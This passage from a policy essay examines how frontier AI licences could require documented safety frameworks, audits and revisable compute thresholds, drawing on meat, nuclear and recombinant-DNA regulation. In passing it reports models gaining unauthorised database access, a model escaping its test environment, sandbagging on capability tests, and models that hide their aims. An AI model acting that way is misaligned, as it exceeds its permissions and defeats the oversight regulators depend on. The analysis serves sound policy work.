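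A developer could still choose someone who will never use the power to stop work. A head of safety who has stopped nothing in two years may have had no reason to, or may have been afraid to. An inspector can partly tell these cases apart by reading the objections staff raised in that time and asking why each job went ahead.

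## Requiring and checking a documented risk process

A licence can require a developer to write and follow a safety framework that specifies when work must stop, while letting the developer decide most of the framework's content. A head of safety who stops a release and a board that wants to overrule that decision both need grounds, and both can consult the framework for them.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gave this approach its name. The government requires companies to study their own risks and plan how to control them. Governments usually regulate instead by telling companies what equipment to use or limiting how much harm they may cause.

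American meat plants have worked this way since the late 1990s. Each plant lists what could contaminate the food at every stage and finds the points where it can prevent this, such as cooking. It sets a limit for each point, perhaps a minimum temperature, and records whether it keeps to the limit. If it breaks a limit, it must find out why and keep the affected food off the market. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) offers examples but lets plants choose their own limits.

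Coglianese and Lazer expect the approach to be most useful when officials cannot easily measure the harm and when companies differ from one another or change quickly. Frontier AI meets both conditions. Catastrophes are too rare to count, and a safeguard designed for a chatbot may not suit a company that runs thousands of agents.

The approach also assumes that companies understand their risks better than officials do. Meat plant operators know their own production lines, and microbiologists know what temperature kills salmonella. AI developers know more about their models than any government does, but nobody has found a comparable safety limit for a model, so a developer may follow its plan perfectly and still have set the wrong limits.

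### Requiring both the plan and its execution

A company will plan voluntarily if it expects the results to be worth more than the planning costs. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm with a 10% chance of finding a change that saves it $1 million, so the search is worth $100,000 on average. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that it finds a hazard that officials will make it fix for $2 million:

0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

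An AI developer that expects officials to delay a release whenever it finds a dangerous ability has a reason to search half-heartedly. Developers will also write fewer plans if a licence only makes them carry out the plans they choose to write, and they can ignore the expensive parts if it only makes them write plans. Coglianese and Lazer think most problems call for requiring developers both to write plans and to carry them out, with penalties for failing to do either.

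Recent AI laws and bills require developers to write a risk framework and follow it. The FRONTIER Act's July text would make large developers "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a framework, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. California's SB 53 imposes similar duties. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can monitor and the state can enforce.

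### What a framework must cover

| Rule | Required contents | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Capability thresholds, safeguards, release and internal-use decisions, use of outside assessors, weight security, incident response, internal governance | The attorney general can seek penalties, but there is no required audit |
| RAISE Act | Similar subjects | The attorney general can seek penalties |
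| FRONTIER Act, July text | Risk thresholds and assessments, weight security, incident response, release and internal-use decisions | An annual audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers |
| EU Code of Practice | Tiers of risk, criteria for acceptable risk, safeguards, and who is responsible for them | The Commission's AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model |

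SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must address but lets developers decide how strict to be on each. The FRONTIER Act would let a new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, set minimum requirements within 180 days. The EU's Code asks signatories to decide in advance how much risk they will accept and not to release a model that exceeds that level.

Developers also have to update their frameworks as models change. California requires large developers to review theirs at least once a year and to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, according to Enterprise AI World's *California Becomes First State to Pass Landmark AI Regulation into Law*. A developer could therefore weaken its framework on 1 May, release a model under the weaker version on 2 May and not tell the public until 31 May. Tying the licence to the version the developer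 filed would prevent this.

Writing the document is cheap. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, cite one estimate that the paperwork for a federal rule on chemical accidents takes managers close to 100,000 hours a year, which is under seven hours for each of the more than 15,000 sites covered. A frontier developer's framework needs far more work, but even 20 full-time staff at $500,000 each would cost only $10 million a year. The safeguards and delays that the framework calls for can cost much more, so a developer may prefer to promise little.

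### Vague and checkable commitments

A Massachusetts regulation on toxic chemicals requires plants to show "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using less. The federal rule on chemical accidents is much more specific and requires written instructions for eight situations, including startup, emergency shutdown and departures from the plan. An inspector can see at once whether the instructions for an emergency shutdown are missing, but two inspectors may disagree about what effort is reasonable.

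Coglianese and Lazer warn that officials may be unable to enforce vague criteria in a non-arbitrary way, and that some inspectors will read them in the company's favour. An AI developer's commitments can have the same problem. These invented examples show how a drafter might fix it:

| Subject | Vague commitment | Checkable commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Senior leaders will carefully review significant risks before release. | The head of safety will sign a risk report and file it with the regulator ten days before any customer uses the model. |
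| Internal use | We will monitor internal use as appropriate. | No model will run as an agent on company systems unless its actions are logged, and we will keep the logs for two years. |
| Safeguards | We will apply safeguards proportionate to the risk. | Every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP will have filters against help with biological weapons. |

A commitment can be easy to check and still do nothing to improve safety. For example, an inspector could confirm that a company holds a safety meeting every Monday, even if the meetings are useless. Very detailed rules also remove the flexibility that was the reason for letting companies write their own plans.

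The FDA, which also oversees fish and juice processors, deals with this by combining a general rule with detailed guidance. A processor can depart from the guidance if it shows scientifically that its own method is as safe. Officials could do the same for AI and revise the guidance faster than a legislature can revise a statute. But a developer with an unusual safeguard would often struggle to prove it was equivalent. Cautious companies might then follow the guidance exactly, which would make it binding in practice.

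### Existence, compliance and adequacy

An inspector can check in an afternoon that a framework exists, by comparing its headings with the list in the statute. Checking that the developer follows it takes longer, because the inspector has to check each commitment against records, such as whether the head of safety signed the risk report before the first customer logged in. SB 53 helps by forbidding large developers to make materially false statements about their compliance with their frameworks.

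Adequacy is much harder to check, because the inspector has to decide whether the plan would control the risk if everyone followed it. The USDA had inspectors in every meat plant, but a government review in 2002 found that they could judge whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

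Coglianese and Lazer report that the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44. Of those, 42 had incomplete hazard analyses. The 47 were slightly under 1% of all plants and may not have been typical. Still, a plant can faithfully carry out an incomplete plan, and an inspector who checks only whether the plant follows its plan will find nothing wrong.

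The FDA inspected each fish processor about once a year, but in about half the visits the product line its inspectors had chosen was not running, so they could only read paperwork. AI inspectors should therefore visit during a training run or a release decision, when they can see whether staff follow the framework.

An AI regulator would have one advantage over both agencies because it would supervise very few companies. Canada approves fish processors' plans before they take effect, while the FDA, which has more plants than it can handle, reviews them afterwards. Even if every frontier developer needed a licence, officials could probably read each developer's framework before granting one. They would need staff who understood the technology well enough to notice what a framework left out. Omissions would be hard to notice because a developer can use its special knowledge to conceal hazards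 as well as to find them.

### Auditors and verification organisations

Officials can also hand much of the checking to outsiders. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028.

The FRONTIER Act's July text would require separate assessments of compliance and adequacy. A large developer would have an annual audit to check whether it complies, and would publish a redacted report. A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation to assess whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards control catastrophic risk well enough. The organisation could see unredacted records at any time. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk,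 it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then restrict the model.

How much an audit proves depends on what the auditor may see. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first, which they recommend as a baseline for frontier AI in general, matches the best current practice in AI. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mainly about a particular system. At the second level, which they propose as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors get more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. A framework contains promises about the whole company, including its internal use of models, so an audit of compliance needs at least the second level.

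Auditors also need a reason to report bad news. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, a strict auditor may lose the client. For this reason, Coglianese and Lazer expect private auditors to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors. Officials would then have to find out both whether the company broke the rules and whether the auditor should have noticed.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their verification organisation, but would require a congressional watchdog to report each year on whether these organisations were independent of the industry. A licensing authority could do more by assigning the auditors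 itself and collecting their fees from developers. It could also repeat some of the audits, but with only a dozen or so developers, it would take years to learn which auditors were lenient.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

A verification organisation needs a standard for deciding whether a framework is adequate. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, safeguards are acceptable if they "ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". This is sensible in principle, since a minuscule chance of disaster would be a poor reason to ban a model that cured several cancers, but it is much less helpful to an assessor deciding whether a particular framework is adequate.

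Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the probability of catastrophe is below 2%. One organisation estimates 0.5%, an expected loss of $5 billion, and approves the safeguards. Another estimates 5%, or $50 billion, and rejects them. Nobody has a record of similar models that would show which estimate is right, so the outcome depends on which organisation the developer hired. The estimate of benefits is just as open to argument, and the developer will usually supply it.

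A developer can also meet the benchmark without taking cheap precautions. If both sides agree on a probability of 1.5%, the expected loss is $15 billion and the model passes. A safeguard costing $100 million might halve the probability and save $7.5 billion on average, but the benchmark does not require it because the model's benefits already outweigh the risk. A drafter could also require the developer to adopt any further safeguard whose expected benefit clearly exceeds its cost. Assessors would still need to estimate probabilities, but they could often agree that a safeguard was worth having without agreeing on how dangerous the model was.

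### California's first year

SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The Carnegie study that Ziosi co-wrote in November 2026 calls the law's approach "trust but verify". California trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and officials then check their claims. The study describes SB 53 partly as a way to produce evidence for later laws, since lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave people exposed.

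In that first year, some dangers that had been hypothetical when the law passed became real. According to the study, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The study concludes that California still needs more people and organisations able to assess models, and better information about serious incidents, and that it must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state has yet to decide, among other things, how detailed a framework should be.

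None of this shows whether SB 53 has made anyone safer. The law had been in force for about ten months, and the companies had replaced their best models in that time. New York and Illinois have nevertheless followed California with similar frameworks before the effects of its law are known.

### What planning laws achieved elsewhere

The best evidence that compulsory planning changes outcomes comes from factories. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted management-based rules for plants that used toxic chemicals. Bennear's *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007) used the difference between states as a natural experiment, with data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants. According to *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (2004), a progress report on the research for the Environmental Protection Agency, the study compared changes in toxic releases at plants subject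 to the rules with changes at plants that were not. Comparing changes removes the effect of any permanent difference between the plants, such as size.

Plants under the planning laws cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants elsewhere, according to Coglianese and Nash. They were also more likely to change their processes to create less pollution. For rough comparison, the average plant in a separate sample of about 7,000 released around 250,000 pounds a year (Bui 2011, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*).

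The main weakness of this evidence is that plants report their own releases, and only for chemicals they use above a certain amount. A plant that falls just below the cut-off drops out of the figures even though it still pollutes. According to the EPA report, a companion study found that this might account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. That share may not apply to Bennear's estimate, but the national data have similar cut-offs. Plants in states that pass planning laws may also have already been improving faster.

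It is hard to say how long such an effect would last under licensing. Companies would probably find the cheapest improvements in their first plan, leaving fewer for later ones. But participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash summarise expected some gains to come slowly, because what a company learns may not affect its factories until it designs a new product. AI developers release new products much more often, so they could use what they learn sooner, but their plans would also go out of date sooner.

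Food safety gives weaker support. After the meat rules took effect, the USDA found 10% to 60% less salmonella, depending on the product. Illness from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. The figures are encouraging, but there was no comparison group of plants without the rules, and the department's closer reviews showed that many plants may not have had a proper plan.

There is even less evidence that a voluntary programme for the metal-finishing industry worked. More than 300 firms joined and reported lower pollution than in 1992, but many of the improvements came before the programme began in 1998. Jason Scott Johnston, who studied it, concluded that its effect was limited at best. Officials could easily make a similar mistake with AI by crediting a law for safety frameworks that the leading developers had written before any law required them to.

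Bui's results suggest that the ability to verify matters a great deal. Penalties for failing to report toxic releases mostly did not change plants' behavior, except with substances that regulators could easily monitor. Technical help and education worked best. The National Academies review *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* found a lack of systematic research on which kinds of safety regulation work, and when.

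Using fewer chemicals can also save a factory money. Massachusetts required plants to write plans but not to carry them out, and about 80% of those surveyed said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans. An AI developer gains much less from delaying a profitable model. Bennear's study is therefore good evidence that compulsory planning leads companies to find cheap improvements, but weak evidence that it would make them adopt expensive ones.

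### Where capability tests return

Under most frameworks, developers are supposed to add safeguards when a model becomes dangerous enough, and capability tests determine when that is. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The FRONTIER Act has a similar requirement, and the EU's Code defines its risk tiers mainly by what a model can do.

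A developer's framework might require stronger filters if a model scores above 60% on a test of biological knowledge. If the model scores 55% and the developer releases it with ordinary filters, an auditor can confirm from the records that the developer followed its framework.

An auditor deciding whether the framework is adequate must ask why the threshold is 60%, and whether a model that scores 55% could still help somebody make a weapon. The earlier doubts about token budgets and sandbagging also apply. The licence now depends on the test indirectly, through a document written by the developer, who also chose the test and the pass mark.

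A regulator could avoid these questions by checking only whether developers follow their own frameworks. That would be consistent, but officials would be enforcing whatever each company had promised, so a developer that set its threshold at 95% would pass as easily as one that set it at 60%.

### Parts that work without tests

Much of a framework can still be judged without knowing what a model can do:

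| Part of the framework | Does judging its adequacy need a capability test? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security for weights | No | Audits and staged attacks |
| Incident detection and response | No | Drills |
| Who approves a release, and who can stop it | No | Signed decisions, past objections |
| Logging and review of internal use | Mostly not | Samples of logs and transcripts |
| Strength of safeguards such as filters | Partly | Attempts to get past them |
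| When stronger safeguards begin | Yes | Size or cost, as a rough substitute |

Experts can test a filter by trying to get past it, without first establishing how dangerous the model is. If they succeed within an hour, the filter is weak. But how strong the filter needs to be depends on what the model could do without it.

The USDA combined plans with direct tests of meat for salmonella and *E. coli*. An AI regulator could similarly combine plans with drills and staged attacks, and require a minimum result on them. The statute should explicitly give it that power. In 2001 a federal appeals court decided that the USDA's salmonella standards exceeded its legal authority, partly because they counted contamination already on the meat when it arrived at the plant.

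The last row of the table is the hardest to replace. As with weight security, strong safeguards could apply from the start to every model above a certain size. Test results could then be grounds for adding safeguards but not for removing them.

Requiring safeguards on every model also restricts harmless models and the people who use them. If a model receives a million legitimate biology questions a day and its filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, 10,000 go unanswered. Developers would soon ask for exemptions, relying mainly on low capability test scores as evidence. Officials could refuse every request, which would treat all developers alike but prevent a lot of useful work. If they grant some, they need to say in advance what evidence is enough, and exemptions will again depend on capability tests.

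## Revising the criteria as evidence comes in

Model size is only a rough guide to when strong safeguards should begin, and most other numbers in a licence are rough too. A legislature that chooses them before anyone can measure the danger will get some wrong, so the statute needs a way to correct them. Nuclear regulators and molecular biologists once had the same problem, and both began with informed guesses that they later replaced with better ones, though the biologists did so much faster.

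### Ways to change a number

A drafter can use any of four tools or combine them. The clauses in this table are invented examples.

| Tool | Example clause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The 10²⁶ threshold lapses after two years unless the regulator renews it and gives reasons. | Deadlock can end a rule that still works |
| Scheduled review | The regulator reviews the threshold every year and publishes its findings. | Nothing has to change afterwards |
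| Index | The threshold falls each January in line with the past year's gain in training efficiency. | Somebody has to choose whose estimate to use |
| Power to amend by rule | The regulator may set the threshold anywhere from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP after public comment. | Companies will lobby the regulator |

An earlier House draft, the GAAIA, would have ended its transparency and audit duties for frontier developers after three years unless Congress reauthorised them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. This would have forced Congress to revisit the law, but it would also have let opponents end the duties by blocking a vote. It would be safer to replace an expired threshold with a stricter default, such as 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers would then want the review to finish on time, whereas they would have reason to delay it if expiry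 left no threshold.

Expiry dates suit emergency measures better, because evidence about an emergency should arrive within weeks. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, under the FRONTIER Act's July text, a provisional order restricting a model would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. Officials could renew a final order only if they made a new finding.

Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology is to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

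An index changes the number without a new decision each time. If lawmakers want a threshold to keep covering the same level of ability, they can divide it by the gain in training efficiency:

Tₜ = T₀ × E₀ / Eₜ

Here T₀ is the original threshold, E₀ is training efficiency when the law passed and Eₜ is efficiency t years later. If efficiency rises sixfold in a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP falls to 1.7 × 10²⁵, compared with 2.5 × 10²⁵ if it rises fourfold. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need a licence under the first estimate but not under the second. The statute should therefore name the body that publishes the estimate. It could also cap the yearly change, for example at a factor of three, to limit the effect of one bad estimate.

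Lawmakers could instead tie the threshold to a model's rank. In a 2025 study also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, written for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues recommended that compute thresholds pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They doubted that a threshold could track a fixed level of ability for long. But a company planning a training run does not know what its rivals will train, so under a ranking it cannot tell whether it will need a licence. Officials could solve this by calculating the threshold each January from the previous year's models and keeping it for twelve months.

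### A threshold that can only rise

The U.S. House's July text of the FRONTIER Act combines scheduled review with a power to amend. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have to review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years, decide whether to increase them, and publish the reasons. The aim is to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others.

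The Under Secretary could not always achieve that aim, because the bill allows only increases to the threshold. Suppose a review found that more efficient training now allowed developers to build dangerous models with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Under Secretary could publish this finding, but only Congress could lower the threshold to cover those models.

One reason to allow increases is that inflation erodes the revenue and spending thresholds, and another is that cheaper hardware brings more harmless models above the compute threshold. Congress may also not want an appointed official to extend the law to small companies it chose to leave out. A permitted range, as in the table's last row, would address that concern and still let officials lower the threshold.

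The bill also delays each change by at least 180 days. A delay makes sense when a change applies the rules to new developers, who need time to write a safety framework and hire an auditor. But an increase only releases developers from duties, so under the July text the delay would help hardly anyone.

The bill is more flexible about how outside assessors work. An organisation that wants a licence to verify developers would have to explain how its methods will keep pace with the technology, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete.

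All this depends on an office able to do the work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the July text gives the Under Secretary no budget and no special authority to hire technical experts, though several sets of rules would be due within 180 days. The GAAIA draft had authorised $100 million a year for the body that would have done much of the same work. According to Targeted News Service, Representative Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November 2026, with the full text to follow.

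### How the EU can amend its threshold

The European Commission can raise or lower its compute threshold without a new law. The AI Act, reproduced in the Commission's *Article 51*, requires it to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons, but sets no timetable.

The phrase "state of the art" is ambiguous. If it refers to the largest training runs, the threshold should rise as those runs grow. If it refers to what the best models can do, the threshold may need to fall as training becomes more efficient.

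To amend the threshold, the Commission first consults experts from each member state. Under the European Commission's *Article 97*, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object once the Commission adopts the change, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold normally takes effect by the end of that period. The Commission's power to amend the threshold runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal, whereas the duties in the GAAIA draft lapse if lawmakers do nothing.

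So far the Commission has not changed the threshold. France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, as well as a way for developers to rebut the presumption that their model is risky. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later it still had not committed to a change, as Bertuzzi noted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), and in late July the threshold in the Act was still 10²⁵.

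The delay may have done some good. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 24 models would be above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026, close to the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues had in mind. But raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would have excluded most of that year's Claude models, unless the Commission designated them individually. Nobody outside Anthropic could have known this before Kaplan's disclosure in December, and officials need such information to use a power to amend well.

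### Licensing reactors by distance

American officials licensed power reactors for nearly two decades before anyone had published a detailed estimate of how often one would melt. At first they relied on distance. In 1950 an advisory committee to the Atomic Energy Commission proposed a rule of thumb for how far the public should live from a reactor:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the distance in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A small reactor of 50,000 kilowatts needed about 2.2 miles. A large modern one of 3 million kilowatts would need 17 miles, which means an empty circle of about 940 square miles. Companies wanted to build near their customers, so they enclosed reactors in strong, nearly airtight buildings and asked officials to accept shorter distances.

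In 1962 the commission adopted siting rules based on an assumed worst accident. The standard calculation assumed that half of the reactor's radioactive iodine escaped from the fuel, that half of that settled on surfaces inside the building, and that the building leaked a small fraction of its air each day. Under the rules, a person standing at the edge of the site for two hours could receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. The commission stressed that these were reference values for comparing sites, not acceptable doses.

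With a leak of 0.1% a day, the share of the reactor's iodine that gets out in those two hours is:

0.25 × 0.001 × (2/24) ≈ 0.00002

That is about one part in 48,000. The result depends almost entirely on the building staying intact. In the mid-1960s, experts realised that proposed reactors had become so large that a melted core could breach the building. The commission responded by relying more on emergency cooling systems to stop the core from melting.

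In tests on a small mock-up of a reactor in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water failed to reach the heated core. The mock-up differed from a real reactor in important ways, but officials had no better evidence that emergency cooling systems worked. They issued interim rules within months. After long public hearings, they lowered the temperature limit for the metal around the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F.

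### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The siting rules described one terrible accident but did not account for how likely it was, or for whether smaller, more common failures might be more dangerous. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to fill both gaps for two real plants. The team listed events that could start an accident, worked out which safety systems had to respond, and estimated how often each would fail.

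Two invented cases show why this changed priorities. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation, and the cooling system fails in one of every 100 such breaks. A small pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the cooling system fails in one of every 50.

Large break: 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000 a year

Small break: 1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1 in 50,000 a year

The small break looks less frightening than the large one but leads to a core melt twenty times as often. Rasmussen's team similarly found that small leaks, equipment breakdowns and human error contributed more to the danger than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had dominated the debate over safety. The team put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

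A review led by the physicist Harold Lewis in 1978 praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing, said it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable.

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. They concluded from other instruments that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactive iodine escaped.

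The accident began with an ordinary fault, made worse by human error, which was the kind of danger that the siting rules had underrated. It also raised doubts about Rasmussen's number. American power reactors had operated for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. At 1 in 20,000 a year, the chance of at least one melted core in that time was about 2%:

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

A single accident suggests the estimate was too low for the plants then running, but it is not enough to calculate a new rate.

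In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the cooling. The reactor was at only 9% power, and they noticed the problem after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer recommended new instructions for operators, but the company did not send them to its customers before the Pennsylvania accident.

Within days of the Three Mile Island accident, regulators sent urgent instructions to similar plants. By November 1980 they had issued a long list of required changes to equipment and training and set up an office to study reports from operating plants. Other revisions took much longer. The accident indicated that the 1962 rules had assumed too much iodine in the air, but regulators did not publish replacement assumptions until 1995.

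### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying something like a tumour virus could escape and infect people. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, published guidelines.

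The guidelines defined four grades of laboratory, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with careful habits, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks. They also graded the bacteria by how poorly the bacteria survived outside the laboratory. One grade required that no more than one in 100 million survive under test conditions. Most experiments used K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

NIH assigned experiments to these grades by judgement. DNA from mammals generally needed stricter containment than DNA from fish or frogs, partly because a virus hidden in mammal DNA seemed more likely to infect people. Nobody had shown that any of this DNA was dangerous. The guidelines worked much like licence conditions for scientists with NIH money, who could lose their grants for breaking them. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

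Evidence then accumulated that the grades were too strict. Researchers had fed K-12 to volunteers and found that it disappeared from their intestines within days. Specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 agreed that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn the strain into an epidemic disease. NIH also tested the risk directly in a P4 laboratory by inserting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into the bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. Bacteria with a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice.

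NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines in December 1978, two and a half years after publishing them. In January 1980 it moved most experiments with the K-12 strain of E. coli to P1, the lowest containment level, and by 1982 it had exempted most of them. An advisory committee considered proposed changes in public, and NIH's director could then approve them without going to Congress.

Susan Wright, a historian of science, later argued that scientists had formed their consensus partly in closed meetings and had an interest in ending the restrictions. The relaxation also covered more than the evidence did, since the mouse test used only one virus and the feeding studies used only one strain. Decades of experiments without an epidemic have since supported the decision, but that evidence did not exist in 1980.

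### What let both fields learn, and whether AI has it

Both regulators could demand information from the people they supervised. Reactor owners had to report faults, and NIH required institutions to register experiments. Frontier AI developers face some similar requirements, though current incident reporting covers little. A licence could also require each developer to record its compute, security, drill results and later incidents in a common format, so that officials could eventually check whether the criteria predict incidents.

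Suppose that six developers pass their drills and average two minor incidents each a year, while six others fail and average four. Officials would expect 12 incidents in the first group and 24 in the second. Dividing the difference by its typical random variation gives:

(24 − 12) / √(24 + 12) = 2

One year of data would give fair evidence that drills predict minor incidents, provided that both groups detect them equally well. If serious incidents were a hundred times rarer, collecting equally strong evidence would take a century. Officials can therefore learn fairly quickly from incident counts whether a condition reduces ordinary failures, but they may never learn this way whether it prevents catastrophes.

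The nuclear commission and NIH could also change their own rules. The European Commission can change its compute threshold, but California's officials can only recommend changes, and Congress has not yet passed any of its frontier AI bills. It also matters whether a regulator can both relax and tighten its rules. NIH mostly needed to relax its rules, while nuclear regulators mostly needed to tighten theirs, and nobody yet knows whether AI rules will need to be relaxed or tightened. A regulator that may only raise a threshold could relax its rules, as NIH did in 1980, but could not tighten them, as the nuclear commission did after Three Mile Island.

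Reactor hazards appeared in small accidents before a large one, and biologists could look for the hazards of their own work in mice. Some AI hazards also appear early. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan announcing the FRONTIER Act's introduction in July 2026, Representative Houchin cited a model that had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week.

Other AI hazards may give no such warning. If a model helps somebody make a weapon, the first visible sign could be the attack, and a model that hides its aims may not cause any small accidents. AI experiments are also harder to contain. The polyoma mice stayed in their laboratory, but in AISI's July test, models acted against real people outside the test. Even a clear warning is useless if nobody passes it on, as Davis-Besse showed.

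### The case that AI changes too fast

Thirteen years passed between the reactor siting rules and the Reactor Safety Study. NIH took about three and a half years to move most E. coli K-12 work to ordinary laboratories, but a frontier developer can replace its best model several times in that period. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, two years could pass before a new problem was reviewed, and at least another 180 days before a change took effect. If training efficiency rose sixfold a year, developers would need only about 1/88 as much compute for the same ability after those two and a half years.

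A more basic difficulty is that evidence about AI becomes outdated. Reactors of one design ran for decades, so a fault at one plant provided information about the others, and the K-12 strain had not changed by the time the mouse results arrived. By the time a study of an AI model is finished, the developer may have replaced the model with one that has different abilities. Erben and colleagues wrote that their recommendations on compute thresholds would probably have been different a year earlier.

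This is a strong argument against relying on slow studies of particular models to set compute thresholds or grades of safeguard, but a weaker one against conditions that concern the company. A developer's network, security staff and way of handling alarms change more slowly than its models do, so last year's drills and staged attacks still provide useful evidence about the company this year.

Regulators can also act before they fully understand a problem, as nuclear officials did within days of Three Mile Island. Emergency orders that expire quickly would let AI officials do the same while they write a better permanent rule. But an official who keeps renewing temporary orders is effectively making permanent rules without public comment, so the statute should limit the number of renewals.

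The other answer is to slow the technology down. Berg's pause in 1974 gave biologists time to write rules before they did the experiments that worried them most. The pause was brief and voluntary, and the scientists who observed it were a fairly small group with much less money at stake than AI companies have. The draft SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth could have a similar effect. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt models almost as soon as the bill passed, but they consider the 18-month wait for most other measures far too long.

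## Testing the criteria for arbitrariness

A statute has to set initial numbers even if it lets officials correct them later. A company that fails to get a licence in the first year can ask why the number was not slightly different, what the condition has to do with safety, or why a rival with a similar record succeeded. The table rates how seriously each of these objections weakens each kind of condition.

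| Condition | Arbitrary line | Weak link to harm | Unguided discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Serious: models just above and below 10²⁶ FLOP barely differ | Serious: counting operations makes no model safer | Slight, once the statute says what to count |
| Weight security | Slight: each level names an attacker | Slight: theft ends the developer's control | Moderate: experts disagree about the higher levels |
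| Fitness and track record | Moderate: a five-year look-back could be four or six | Slight for lying to officials, serious for minor lapses | Serious |
| Incident detection and reporting | Moderate: deadlines and pass marks | Moderate: it limits later harm more than the first incident | Slight for drills, moderate for deciding what is reportable |
| Safety staff | Slight for people on duty, serious for a share of compute | Moderate for people on duty, serious for a share of compute | Moderate: someone decides what counts as safety work |
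| Documented risk process | Moderate: the developer picks its own thresholds | Moderate: planning mainly produces cheap improvements | Slight for compliance, serious for adequacy |

Licensing conditions that leave officials little discretion tend to have cutoffs that are hard to defend. When a condition uses a precise number, someone has already made the decision for officials by choosing where to set it.

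### Having a line and choosing where it goes

A town with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour cannot show that 30 is safe and 31 is dangerous. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so it is only about 7% higher at 31 than at 30. Someone could object to any other limit on the same grounds, so this is an objection to having speed limits at all. The town can still justify choosing 30 over 60, because a car has four times as much kinetic energy at 60.

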